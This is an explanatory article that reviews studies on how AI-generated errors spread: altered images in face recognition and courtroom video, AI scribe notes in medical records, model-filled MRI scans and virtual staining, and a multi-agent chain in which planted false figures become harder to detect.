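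Between October 2011 and April 2017, New York police made 2,878 arrests after face recognition searches. The records don't show how many of those searches used an altered picture, or how many of the people arrested were innocent. Police usually treat a match as a lead that needs further evidence. But an officer who reviews a match by comparing the candidate with the edited picture will see the same invented features that the software used. The comparison is a real check only if the officer uses the original photograph, which doesn't exist if the search used a sketch.

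Sandra Ristovska, who studies video evidence, worries that people trust a match more once AI has processed a low-quality picture. University of Colorado Boulder's *Deepfakes and AI in the courtroom* (2025) quotes her on this and cites a Washington Post investigation that found at least eight wrongful arrests after face recognition matches. That count covers face recognition in general, not specifically searches with altered pictures.

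Some police rules limit who may make such comparisons. Minneapolis Police Department's *Statements Regarding Surveillance Video Identifications and Comparisons* (2026), which took effect six days before Renee Good's death, bars case reports from stating that anyone other than a trained forensic video analyst has identified a person from surveillance footage. The policy does not apply to people on social media, who named Steve Grove without police involvement.

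### AI-enhanced footage in court

A trial gives the other side a chance to object to an altered picture. In *Washington v. Puloka*, prosecutors charged Joshua Puloka with three murders over a 2021 shooting that a bystander had filmed on a phone. The 10-second video was already in evidence. According to Criminal Legal News' *When AI Invents the Pixels*, the defence hired an expert to enhance it with Topaz Video AI, a commercial program, and the video editor Adobe Premiere Pro. The defence said the video would show Puloka trying to calm the situation before shooting in self-defence. CaseBriefsCo's *State v. Puloka* reports that the enhanced version had about sixteen times as many pixels as the original, and that some shapes and colours had changed.

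On March 29, 2024, Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced video. Washington courts apply the Frye test, under which a new scientific technique is admissible only if the relevant experts generally accept it. Filmmakers widely use Topaz's software, but Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* explains that the judge treated forensic video analysts as the relevant experts, and they had not accepted it. The judge also found that the video would confuse the issues and muddle the eyewitness testimony. Gizmodo quotes him as writing that the software used "opaque methods" to show what the model "thinks" should be there.

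Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* describes the question as apparently new to the courts. The decision has limited value as precedent because it came from a trial court and concerned what people in a video did rather than who they were. It also depends on what experts accept at the time. Newman (2024), in *Court Excludes AI-Enhanced Videos from Trial Evidence*, reports that leaders of the American Bar Association's litigation section supported the ruling but expect that courts may eventually accept similar technology. Law Week Colorado's *AI adds complexity to challenges with video evidence* calls the law on enhanced footage less settled than the law on filming in public.

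Excluding enhanced video from trial also doesn't stop investigators from using it beforehand. Resch argues in *Digital Parallel Construction* that the most dangerous use of AI may be a processing step that the prosecutor doesn't show. An investigator could sharpen a face, search with it and find a suspect, and the jury might see only the original footage. Norman and Farid recommend that agencies record every restoration, including the models, their settings and when they used them. A defence expert with that record and the original picture could repeat the search without the restoration and see whether the suspect's name still appears.

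## What happens when an AI-written note enters the medical record?

An *AI scribe* is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note, which the doctor then checks and signs. *Are AI scribes safe?* (Shryock, 2025) reports that an estimated 30% of physician practices use one. At a National Academies workshop in April 2026, Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), described one scribe's error. A patient was having serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. The clear decision was to stop the drug, but the scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus."

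Nothing in that sentence looks wrong, because the patient had been taking tacrolimus. Only someone who had been in the room or had a recording could tell that it reversed the decision.

### From speech to decision support

A scribe typically works in two stages. Speech recognition turns the audio into a transcript, and a language model turns the transcript into a draft. In the tacrolimus case, the first stage might have mistranscribed the decision, or the second might have confused an earlier remark about the drug with the plan. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), an audit of three commercial scribes, reports a similar error that clearly arose after the clinician spoke. The clinician proposed a thumb splint, immediately withdrew the suggestion and chose a wrist brace, but two of the scribes recorded the thumb splint as treatment given.

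When the doctor signs the AI-written draft, it becomes the doctor's statement. Maxim Topaz, a researcher at Columbia University, told Shryock that liability for errors now falls mostly on clinicians and their organisations. In Great Britain, a scribe that summarises a consultation for a clinician to review doesn't count as a medical device, and Fox and colleagues point out that this ruling depends on the review. The signature adds no information about the patient, and it is evidence for a sentence only to the extent that the doctor would have corrected an error in it.

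A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a doctor's signature on an AI-written note supports each sentence in it. Suppose doctors never change a correct sentence and catch a share c of the wrong ones. A correct sentence is then 1/(1 − c) times as likely as a wrong one to survive review. If the doctor signs without reading, c is 0 and the ratio is 1, so the signature is no evidence that a sentence is correct.

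*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) gives some idea of c. It reports a trial in a children's emergency department in which 153 children were randomly assigned to ordinary discharge documents or ones drafted by a language model, and 117 cases were analysed. Doctors removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly. The likelihood ratios are 5.5 for the first kind of error and about 1.4 for the second. If a statement had a 90% chance of being right before review, surviving review would raise that to 98% if the possible error was of the first kind, but only to about 93% if it was of the second. These are rough values from small counts, but the difference between them is large.

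Hirschtick's "PE" was an error of the second kind. The doctor in that case could at least see the ambiguous abbreviation in the record. If a model had written out "pulmonary embolus", nothing would have shown that the term was originally an abbreviation.

Polished drafts may also get less scrutiny. The Becker's Hospital Review article *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a pilot on 100 hospital admissions in which junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI-written summaries than of the physician-written ones. The senior doctors who reviewed the summaries found more inaccuracies in those that had started as AI drafts.

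The error is probably easiest to catch when the doctor signs the note, because the doctor still remembers the conversation and later readers have only the note. *AI in Clinical Practice*, a set of workshop slides by the emergency physician John Lee, traces an error from a signed note into the patient's problem list, disease registries and the hospital's analytics. The next AI summary draws on the old notes and repeats the error as confirmed history, which Lee calls "laundered history".

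The same thing could have happened to the tacrolimus patient, though Yazdany didn't report that it did. A summary for the next appointment might list tacrolimus as a current drug, and a decision-support program using that summary wouldn't flag a refill request. A doctor who then found the drug in the note, the summary and the refill history might take them as three sources, though all three came from one sentence in one draft. A label saying that AI wrote the sentence might prompt someone to check it, but wouldn't show what the doctor had decided.

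### How often are the drafts wrong?

Fox and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations through the three scribes and collected 565 notes. No real patients took part. UK clinicians saw actors in 57 of the consultations, another 45 came from a research collection of US clinic encounters, and the research team wrote the remaining 40.

A language model searched the notes in twelve separate passes and flagged 13,678 possible errors. Two models from different companies then reviewed the 5,898 it had rated important enough, with instructions to reject every one they defensibly could, and a third model settled disagreements. The 618 that remained were in 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%).

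Some of the errors were details the scribes made up when the audio was unclear. When one patient's name was inaudible, the scribe called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. When another patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, the note recorded a definite aspirin allergy. That patient had chest pain, for which aspirin can be an urgent treatment. Two of the scribes also recorded physical examinations that could not have happened, because the consultations were by telephone.

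The scribes had no patient records, but in a hospital the system would often fill in the name, sex and date. If invented identities and dates are not counted, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

Two doctors checked samples of the surviving errors without knowing the models' verdicts. One upheld 20 of 21, and the other, who had no part in the study, upheld 12 of 12. But they also upheld all 13 rejected errors mixed into the samples. Either the models rejected many real errors, or doctors asked to check a flagged error tend to agree with the flag.

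Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They generated 450 notes from 25 consultation transcripts using 18 set-ups, and 50 doctors compared the notes with the transcripts sentence by sentence. Of the notes' 12,999 sentences, 1.47% contained something the transcript didn't support, and 44% of those could have changed the diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. The notes left out 3.45% of the transcript sentences, and about one in six of those omissions was equally serious.

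One of the 18 set-ups added a handoff, in which a model first broke the transcript into short facts and then wrote the note from those facts. Across 25 notes, this set-up produced 25 serious hallucinations and 47 serious omissions, compared with 4 and 24 for a set-up that wrote the note directly from a structured prompt. Other changes to the prompt helped. More detailed style rules cut serious hallucinations from 4 to 1 and serious omissions from 24 to 10.

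Programs that summarise a patient's whole record have a harder task than scribes because they must select which parts to read. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a study of one such tool, made by the hospital record software company Epic, across seven hospitals. An automated detector split 671 summaries into 40,452 pieces of content and flagged 11.79% as hallucinations, or about seven per summary. In a check of just five summaries, the detector's labels had differed from doctors' on about 3% of the pieces. That difference is large relative to 12%, so the headline figure is less certain than it looks.

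On average, the tool drew on only 5.8% of the available notes. A summary can skip many notes without losing much, since about half of the text in medical notes duplicates earlier text, but it could also skip the one note that corrects an earlier mistake. When the tool summarised the same record twice, the two versions had the same meaning only 38% of the time, so two doctors might read different histories of the same patient.

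In another hospital study, doctors were fairly positive about AI-written discharge summaries, according to TechTarget. They found omissions in 25 of 100 summaries, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in 2, and rated 88 as having no potential for harm. They rated one as likely to cause moderate harm, but two independent investigators concluded that it posed no risk.

At UCSF, where Yazdany works, doctors can comment on an AI scribe's note from inside the app. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed the comments from 50,123 consultations with real patients. Medication errors were the largest group, at 18.5% of the safety-related comments. The comments don't give an error rate, because only 55 of the 470 doctors wrote any, one doctor wrote 151 of the 467 comments, and doctors can fix a mistake without reporting it.

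### Why do the published rates differ so widely?

Much of the difference between the rates of 31% and 1.47% comes from the unit. Asgari and colleagues counted sentences, and their notes averaged 29 sentences each. The 191 sentences with hallucinations could have been spread over as many as 191 of the 450 notes, or 42%. Their transcripts came from the same collection of acted UK consultations that Fox and colleagues used, and on that collection the scribes in the later audit made at least one verified error in 43% of notes. The two studies tested different systems and counted different errors, so the near-match may be a coincidence. Still, the thirtyfold gap between 1.47% and 43% may almost disappear when both studies' errors are counted per note.

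The reviewer's standard matters at least as much. Fox and colleagues compared four ways of judging 1,295 suspected errors in 115 of their notes.

| Reviewer | Suspected errors upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter model, told to reject if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Two models and a tiebreaker, same instruction | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| More lenient model, same instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% |
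| Stricter model, told to review as one would before signing | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The first and last rows come from the same model reviewing the same notes under different instructions. It found errors in about a quarter of the notes under one instruction and in nearly all of them under the other. Neither figure is the true rate, because people can reasonably disagree about whether, for example, a finding under the wrong heading is an error.

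The most common type of error also varies between studies. Omissions made up between 54% and 86% of errors in three earlier audits, but only 23% in this one. The models here didn't count a fact as omitted if it appeared anywhere else in the note, and they often rated missing facts as unimportant. When Fox and colleagues instead counted the share of notes with at least one omission, they got 15%, close to the 18% in a study where doctors assessed their own AI-drafted notes.

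A hospital that wants to compare two scribes therefore needs results from the same consultations, the same unit and the same reviewers. Without knowing all three, it can't compare an error rate from a vendor's brochure with one from a journal.

### What do later systems do with an error?

An AI scribe can also pick up errors from what it hears. When a doctor and patient speak different languages, the scribe hears both the original speech and the interpreter's version. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) wrote five English-Spanish consultations with 20 deliberate interpreting errors, had medical students act them out, and played the recordings to two commercial scribes. One scribe carried 11 of the 20 errors (55%) into its notes, and the other carried 12 (60%).

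| Interpreting errors in the note | Scribe A | Scribe B |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's words | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Clinician's words | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Omissions | 6 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Substitutions | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Additions | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The original words were on the recording, so both scribes could have corrected every error. Scribe A sometimes did. For example, an interpreter left out a parent's statement in Spanish that a child was wheezing, but Scribe A's note included it. Scribe B repeated all ten errors in interpreting the patients' words. It may have relied on the English version, but the researchers saw only the final notes, so they couldn't tell whether it had failed to transcribe the Spanish or had transcribed it but not used it.

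An accurate note can also hide an error. In one consultation, the clinician said to take two Tylenol tablets every six hours, and the interpreter told the patient every four. Both scribes wrote six hours. The study counts this as an error that didn't spread, and the notes record the clinician's advice correctly. But a doctor who reads one later will assume the patient was told the same thing.

In another consultation, the clinician asked about black stools or bright red blood, but the interpreter asked only about the blood. The patient said no, and both notes recorded that the patient denied having black stools. Rabotin and colleagues counted this as an error that had spread. Excluding such unsupported denials lowers the rates to 45% and 55%. The study used 20 scripted errors and software from August 2025, so it shows that scribes can pass on interpreting errors, but not how often they do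 so in clinics.

Language models often build on false details in the text they are given. *Multi-model assurance analysis* (Omar, Sorin et al., 2025) tested six models on 300 short case descriptions, each containing one made-up laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease. On average, the models elaborated on the false detail 66% of the time. A prompt designed to reduce hallucinations lowered this to 44%. For GPT-4o, the best of the six, the prompt lowered the rate from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to 0 made no significant difference.

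Newer models may do better on this evaluation, since a model with enough medical knowledge can detect that a test doesn't exist. That knowledge helps much less with "Continue tacrolimus", because the drug is real and the instruction is ordinary. A general warning to be careful wouldn't identify that line as suspect.

The type of document also affects whether models repeat false claims. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports on a test of 20 models, which repeated mistakes more readily from realistic discharge notes than from social media conversations. HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026) gives an example from that research, a discharge summary that advised a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. A model may therefore be more likely to repeat a false claim once the claim is in a clinical note, even if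 nobody has checked it.

*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) reports the closest test of how an AI-written note affects another model that reads it. The study took 300 hospital records that predate language models and had a model rewrite a passage in each. In one version, the model also added a diagnosis that the record didn't support, worded as a possibility. A second model then read the whole record and summarised the patient's stay.

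The added diagnosis appeared in 24.6% of the summaries when it was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it wasn't. Across five other models, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for the first kind of diagnosis and from 2.5% to 23.9% for the second. So the models left out most of the added diagnoses at this step. The ones they included were usually still hedged, and at most 0.6% of the summaries stated the diagnosis as confirmed. That is reassuring, because models paraphrasing radiology reports often made findings sound more certain.

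A hedged diagnosis can still do harm. A doctor reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged only 14 of the planted diagnoses truly unsupported. Seven of those 14 had reached the summary, and the doctor thought five of those would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. Standard measures of summary quality didn't detect the change in the summaries.

Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of AI summaries accumulating in a record. When these summaries made up half of the text, the next model's summary scored about half a point lower for accuracy on a five-point scale than when the record held the same amount of copied human text. This effect is small, about half the normal variation between two runs of the same model. Having a model reword the copied text caused no measurable loss, so the drop seems to come from which information AI summaries include rather than how they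 word it.

These results may not apply to the tacrolimus error. A summary can reasonably leave out a remote possibility, but not a current drug. Summaries would therefore probably keep "Continue tacrolimus" more often than a planted diagnosis, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### How much of the full chain has anyone measured?

No published study appears to trace errors from a real consultation through a signed note and a later model to patient harm. Each study covers one or two of these steps. The audits of AI scribes stop at the draft, the discharge trial stops at the signed document, and the experiments on later models start with errors that researchers planted.

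*Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* had AI agents diagnose simulated patients. One agent invented 728 patient statements and measurements over roughly 214 cases. A checking model blocked 532 of them, and the rest affected the diagnosis in 70% of the cases. That share fell to 36% with a version built for medical work and equipped with extra tools. The agent used its own inventions as evidence and no doctor checked them first, so we can infer little from these figures about a hospital where a doctor reads the result.

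Multiplying the rates from separate studies wouldn't fill the gap, because they cover different errors. The errors in a third of scribe notes include wrong dates and missing sick-note advice, while the 24.6% applies only to one kind of planted diagnosis. In *AI Scribe Safety*, Sorin and Klang (2026) want researchers to follow individual errors from the visit through the draft and signed note to later referrals, orders and AI summaries, and to record whether anyone corrected each error and whether it affected care. Omissions would be the hardest to follow, since a note doesn't show what is missing from it.

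Until someone does this, harm from such a chain is plausible but unmeasured. The tacrolimus case shows that a dangerous error can enter a draft, but not how many such errors the doctor misses, or how many of those a pharmacist, another doctor or the patient would catch.

### Are human notes any better?

Doctors' own notes also often contain mistakes. Asgari and colleagues cite an estimate that a human-written note has on average at least one error and four omissions. Their AI notes averaged 0.4 hallucinated sentences and 3.8 omitted ones, but different reviewers produced the human estimate, and the audit of scribes shows how much a change of reviewers can matter. Topaz told Shryock that clinicians never documented about half of the problems patients raised aloud. A human could also easily have written "Continue tacrolimus" by copying the plan from the previous visit.

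The fairest comparisons have the same reviewers rate both kinds of document without knowing which is which. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians at a Dutch hospital rated 292 pairs. Correctness was similar, but the AI summaries were less complete. Both reviewers of a pair trusted the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the AI's in 85.3%. Healthcare Innovation reports on a UCSF comparison of summaries for 100 hospital stays. The AI summaries had more omissions and inaccuracies, but the doctors' summaries were just as likely to contain hallucination-type errors. Some of the doctors' errors of this type may have been facts they knew but hadn't written down before.

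AI did better on the narrower task of writing one-line summaries. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, reviewers rated AI summaries as more accurate, complete and useful than doctors' summaries. The evidence on scribe notes tends to favor humans. Fox and colleagues cite a comparison of 11 AI scribes with 18 human note-takers, in which the human notes scored higher on every measure. They also cite a vendor's own study that found hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes for the same visits.

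On balance, AI notes seem somewhat worse than careful human notes, and are more often incomplete than false. Comparisons that use actors or take place in research settings can't show whether AI notes are worse than what a tired doctor writes at the end of a shift.

In trials cited by Topaz, AI scribes saved less than a minute per note, with savings of 41 seconds at UCLA and about 34 seconds at Stanford. Doctors may value the relief more than the time. epocrates reports that average burnout fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4 in the hospital study where doctors rated 100 discharge summaries, although a before-and-after comparison can't show that the AI caused the drop.

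Such small savings leave little time for more checking. According to Yazdany's slides, the average progress note grew about 5% after scribes arrived, to 5,961 characters. That is roughly 1,000 words, which take about four minutes to read at an ordinary pace. If a doctor who now skims the drafts started reading each one in full, the extra reading could take several times as long as the time scribes save.

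Fox and colleagues suggest concentrating on where serious errors cluster: drugs and allergies, examinations that never happened, the patient's identity, the diagnosis the doctor gave aloud, and plans recorded as already done. A doctor who checked only the drug list against what they had just decided would have caught "Continue tacrolimus" in a few seconds.

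## What happens when a diagnosis rests on a scan that a model filled in?

A doctor who doubts an AI-written note can ask the patient again, but the gaps in a medical scan are hard to see once a model has filled them. Each measurement an MRI scanner takes captures how strongly one wave pattern runs through a whole slice of the body, and a computer combines the measurements into a picture. A full set takes minutes, so hospitals increasingly take only a fraction of the measurements and have a neural network estimate the rest. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 80 devices that use AI to reconstruct images, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues, 2026).

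### How a lesion can vanish from an image that fits the data

A scanner's measurements are y = Ax, where x is the true image, written as a list of pixel values, and A describes what the scanner measures. If there are fewer measurements than pixels, infinitely many images fit the same y. The *null space* of A is the set of changes to an image that leave every measurement the same.

In a simple example, an image has two pixels and the scanner measures only their sum. The true values are 9 and 1, where the 9 is a lesion, so the scanner records 10. The model returns 5 and 5, which also add up to 10, so its image fits the measurement perfectly even though the lesion is gone. The two images differ by 4 and −4. These differences add up to zero, so they lie in the null space of the measurement, and no comparison with the measurement can reveal them.

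The model fills in 5 and 5 because of how it was trained. Suppose that among training images with a sum of 10, 98% were 5 and 5, 1% were 9 and 1, and 1% were 1 and 9. A model trained to minimise the average squared error returns the average of these images, 5 and 5, which is also the most common image. The patient still has a 2% chance of a lesion, but the image is a point estimate, so it gives a diagnostic model no information about that chance.

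Morshuis, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Mind the Detail* that some reconstructed knee scans were too smooth to show thinned cartilage or a badly sprained ligament. They then altered the reconstructions to differ as much as possible in medically relevant areas while still fitting the measurements exactly. A detection model found more of the true lesions when it read three such versions than when it read the original reconstruction alone, and its average precision did not fall. A lesion that appears in one version is weak evidence that the patient has it, because the program created the differences on purpose, but it shows that the measurements can't rule the lesion out.

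### Reconstruction, translation and virtual staining

*Reconstruction* starts from raw measurements of the patient, so anyone who has the measurements can at least check the part of the image they determine. *Translation* turns a finished scan into a type of scan that nobody took. For example, a model may turn an ordinary breast MRI into one that looks as if the patient had received a contrast agent, an injected substance that makes tumours stand out. In *virtual staining*, a model predicts how a tissue or cell sample would look under a microscope with the dyes that laboratories normally use to make certain cells or proteins visible.

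If a model generates a contrast scan for a patient who never received the contrast agent, there are no contrast measurements to check it against. Its accuracy depends on how closely contrast uptake correlates with what the scanner did measure. In *Simulating dynamic tumor contrast enhancement in breast MRI*, some generated scans had bright regions that were absent from the real ones, and some showed only part of a tumour as bright. One real scan had dark areas inside a tumour that suggested dead tissue, but the generated version lacked them because they were not clearly visible in the scan without contrast.

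In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (2018), Cohen, Luck and Honari trained models to turn one type of brain MRI into another. They varied the share of tumour images among the training examples of the second type from 0% to 100%, then used a classifier to look for tumours in 300 translated test images. With CycleGAN, a method that can learn from unpaired images, the classifier found more tumours as that share rose. When the training examples of the second type were all healthy, the models removed tumours, and when they all showed tumours, the models added them to healthy brains.

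CycleGAN can remove tumours because its training rewards outputs that resemble the target images as a group. If no image in that group has a tumour, leaving one in makes the output less typical. A simpler method that compared each output with its correct counterpart, pixel by pixel, was more stable, but it also failed on tumours when its training images had none. The classifier was only 80% accurate, and Cohen and colleagues chose extreme mixtures of training images to make the problem visible. They advised against using translated images for direct interpretation, for example by doctors.

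*On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to map the invented parts of a reconstructed image. The method splits the image into a part that the measurements determine and a null-space part that they don't, then compares the null-space part with that of the true image. The researchers trained a network on 2,500 adult brain images and tested it on simulated scans with a third of the usual measurements. For other adults, its reconstructions contained less invented content than those of two methods that had learned nothing from other patients' images. For children, whose scans also came from different machines, it produced false structures, and its errors were comparable to those of the other two methods. A hospital can't make such a map for a patient, because it would need the complete scan that the faster one was meant to replace.

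### How well do diagnostic models read these images?

The most direct test comes from Heidarikahkesh, Schreiter and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Detect What Is Not Injected?*. They took a tumour detector trained on real contrast scans of the breast and ran it on both real and generated contrast scans of the same patients, 69 of whom had cancer. The detector found 63 of the cancers (91%) on the real scans and 58 (84%) on the generated ones. The published counts imply this breakdown:

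| | Found on generated scan | Missed on generated scan |
|---|---|---|
| Found on real scan | 56 | 7 |
| Missed on real scan | 2 | 4 |

The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18), but only nine patients had different results on the two scans, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight gain to a loss of about 16 percentage points. The detector may have found two cancers only on the generated scans by chance, or those scans may have contained real evidence, because the generator used scans of how water diffuses through tissue, which the detector did not receive with the real contrast scan.

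False positives were similar on both kinds of scan, with the detector wrongly marking a median of 5.8 cubic centimetres of tissue outside the main tumour on real scans and 6.1 on generated ones, or roughly a teaspoon. Heidarikahkesh and colleagues measured this volume rather than counting false alarms. They also used a lenient standard for detection, counting a cancer as found if the detector's outline overlapped it at all.

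Wohlrapp and colleagues tested reconstruction on a larger scale, with chest X-rays and brain MRI. They degraded the images, restored them with three kinds of network and passed the results to diagnostic models. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a patient with a finding gets a higher score than one without it. Across 12 chest findings, the average AUC changed by only about 1%. The effect was somewhat larger for subtle findings such as lung lesions, where the AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.77 as the noise increased. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, it stayed at 0.91.

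A stable average can hide changes for particular groups. Wohlrapp and colleagues also compared the diagnostic models' error rates for men and women and found that reconstruction increased the gap by a median of 24%. The original gap averaged only about 5 percentage points, so the typical increase was small in absolute terms. For the chest X-rays, the gap between the sexes changed significantly in 8 of 36 combinations of finding and network, and it grew in all 8. Gaps between age groups were more likely to shrink.

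Neither study shows whether the diagnostic models stay calibrated. AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients. If reconstruction halved every predicted probability, a patient with a 60% chance of disease would be given a 30% chance, but the AUC would stay the same. Heidarikahkesh and colleagues used the detector's yes-or-no output, which contains no probabilities to check.

A detector can also perform better on filled-in images than on complete ones. In *Vision-Language Model-Guided Deep Unrolling Enables Personalized, Fast MRI* (2026), a detector for brain masses had an AUC of 0.833 on images reconstructed from about a quarter of the data, compared with 0.761 on fully sampled images. This is consistent with the data processing inequality because the detector isn't an ideal reader. A vision-language model guided the scanning method, so the result may overstate the method's benefit if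 the guide and the detector respond to similar features.

Sengupta, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Utility of Virtual Staining for Downstream Applications*, tested when virtual staining stops helping. They had five classifiers of different sizes distinguish drug-treated cancer cells from untreated ones. The smallest did better with virtually stained images than with the unstained originals, but the larger ones did worse. The same pattern appeared when they increased one large classifier's training set from 100 to 10,000 images. Virtual staining seems to have made useful features easier for a weak classifier to find, while smoothing away texture that a strong classifier could use. A laboratory with a capable model and plenty of data may therefore get better results from the original images.

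### Do doctors do as well with faster scans?

Several reader studies support accelerated MRI. In *Deep Learning-Driven Abbreviated Shoulder MRI Protocols*, four radiologists read standard, twofold and fourfold accelerated scans of 88 patients. They detected 98–100% of tears in the rotator cuff, the tendons around the shoulder joint, at twofold acceleration and 95–98% at fourfold, with a specificity of 99–100% at both speeds. *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases* found that all three readers had fewer false positives with a newer AI reconstruction, and one reader's fell from 71 to 39. That study compared it with an older AI reconstruction, so it doesn't show how either compares with a conventional one.

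The results for prostate cancer are less clear. In *Diagnostic assessment of artificial intelligence reconstruction on accelerated prostate MRI* (van Lohuizen, Fransen and colleagues, 2026), eight experienced radiologists read scans of 120 patients, 25 of whom had clinically significant cancer. The researchers simulated the faster scans by discarding data from full ones.

| T2-weighted scan | Scan time (min:s) | AUC, this scan alone | AUC, with a full diffusion scan | Sharpness (1–4) |
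|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3:18–8:40 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 2.85 |
| Threefold acceleration | 1:06–2:53 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 3.03 |
| Sixfold acceleration | 0:33–1:27 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 2.94 |

The decline in the third column was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but the 95% interval for sixfold acceleration runs from a gain of 0.05 to a loss of 0.12, so the study doesn't rule out a meaningful loss. The decline was smaller when radiologists also had the diffusion scan, which the researchers had not accelerated. In practice, that scan gives the doctor independent measurements of the same prostate.

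The radiologists rated the threefold images sharper than the standard ones, but their diagnoses were no better. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that AI can widen the gap between how good an image looks and how much information it contains. *The scientific evidence of commercial AI products for MRI acceleration* describes a similar result for a product that generates one type of spine scan from others. Radiologists rated the generated scans higher for visual quality, but agreed slightly less often on whether those scans showed disease.

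A successful reader study covers only the conditions and findings it tested. If the scanner takes different measurements, the null space changes, and what the model puts there depends on its training images. Good results for shoulder tears at fourfold acceleration can't establish that a small brain tumour would still be visible at eightfold. Van Lohuizen and colleagues used scanners from one manufacturer and had few lesions in the transition zone, an inner part of the prostate where this type of scan is especially important. To reduce the risk of invented anatomy, they chose a network that keeps its output consistent with the measurements, but, as in the two-pixel case, this can't rule out errors in the null-space part.

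Reconstruction models are hardest to validate on rare findings. If a certain kind of tumour makes up 1% of cancers, a study with 25 cancers has a 78% chance of including none (0.99^25). The same tumour is also likely to be scarce in the model's training images, so the model is especially likely to erase it, and a study without any such tumours would not detect the error.

Results from radiologists don't automatically apply to a diagnostic model, which may rely on details that people ignore. *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands*, a review of earlier studies, calls for checks against tissue samples and protocols designed for each task, particularly when other AI models will read the images.

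### Does the file record that a model altered the image?

Experts often can't tell by looking whether a model generated an image. In *Label-Free Whole Slide Virtual Multi-Staining Using Dual-Excitation Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Microscopy* (2025), pathologists identified only 1 of 30 virtually stained images as virtual. They took 18 for chemically stained ones and were unsure about 11. They also rated the diagnostic quality of the two kinds as comparable, so the virtual images were hard to identify partly because they were good. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, two neuroradiologists labelled 19.3% of the synthetic MRI images as synthetic, but also 16.7% of the real ones.

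Software might catch some errors that people miss. But *Hallucination Detection in Virtually-Stained Histology* (2024) found that errors aren't necessarily easier to detect in models that make fewer of them. A hospital that chooses the most accurate staining model may therefore get one whose errors are hard to detect.

With a label in the file, people wouldn't have to guess whether a model had filled in part of a scan. Hospitals store most scans in a standard format called DICOM, and a draft amendment from DICOM (2023) proposed a field for synthetic data. Innolitics's published copy of the standard includes the field. It records whether some or all of the content "was made artificially rather than being a faithful representation of acquired data". The field is optional, so a file without it may still contain generated content. DICOM also notes that the field isn't meant to stop people who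 insert fake images deliberately, since they would leave it out.

A virtual contrast scan clearly fits that definition. An AI reconstruction is harder to classify, because its manufacturer could reasonably call it a faithful representation of the measurements, even though training images determined part of it. A yes-or-no field for the whole file also can't show which parts of the image the model supplied, and a diagnostic model that receives only the pixels doesn't get the field.

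## Do errors grow as AI agents pass work to one another?

Researchers can follow an error more easily through a chain of AI agents than through a hospital, because they can read every message the agents exchange. The results of two experiments from 2026 seem to conflict. In one, errors became harder to find as they moved along the chain, while in the other, later agents made fewer unsupported claims than earlier ones.

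### A chain that hides the source

Singh and Pawar tested the four-agent chain from the Boeing example on 140 questions about real company filings. After the Researcher extracted its figures, a program altered two or three of them per question, 346 in all, before the Analyst, Writer and Reviewer did their work. It moved dollar amounts and other large numbers up or down by 15–40%, and percentages by 3–12 percentage points.

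Two detectors then checked each agent's text for the false figures. The first, GPT-4o, acted as an auditor without the filings, so it could only judge whether a figure looked suspicious. The second, a program, compared the numbers with reference answers and with the Researcher's original text.

| Text checked | GPT-4o without sources | Program with the right answers | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
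| Researcher's | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Most of the decline came when the Analyst turned figures into calculations and the Writer turned calculations into prose. Singh and Pawar conclude that the chain itself makes errors invisible, since they say every error was detectable at the start. That slightly overstates their result, because both detectors missed 2.3% of the errors in the Researcher's text, though no error escaped both detectors at all four stages.

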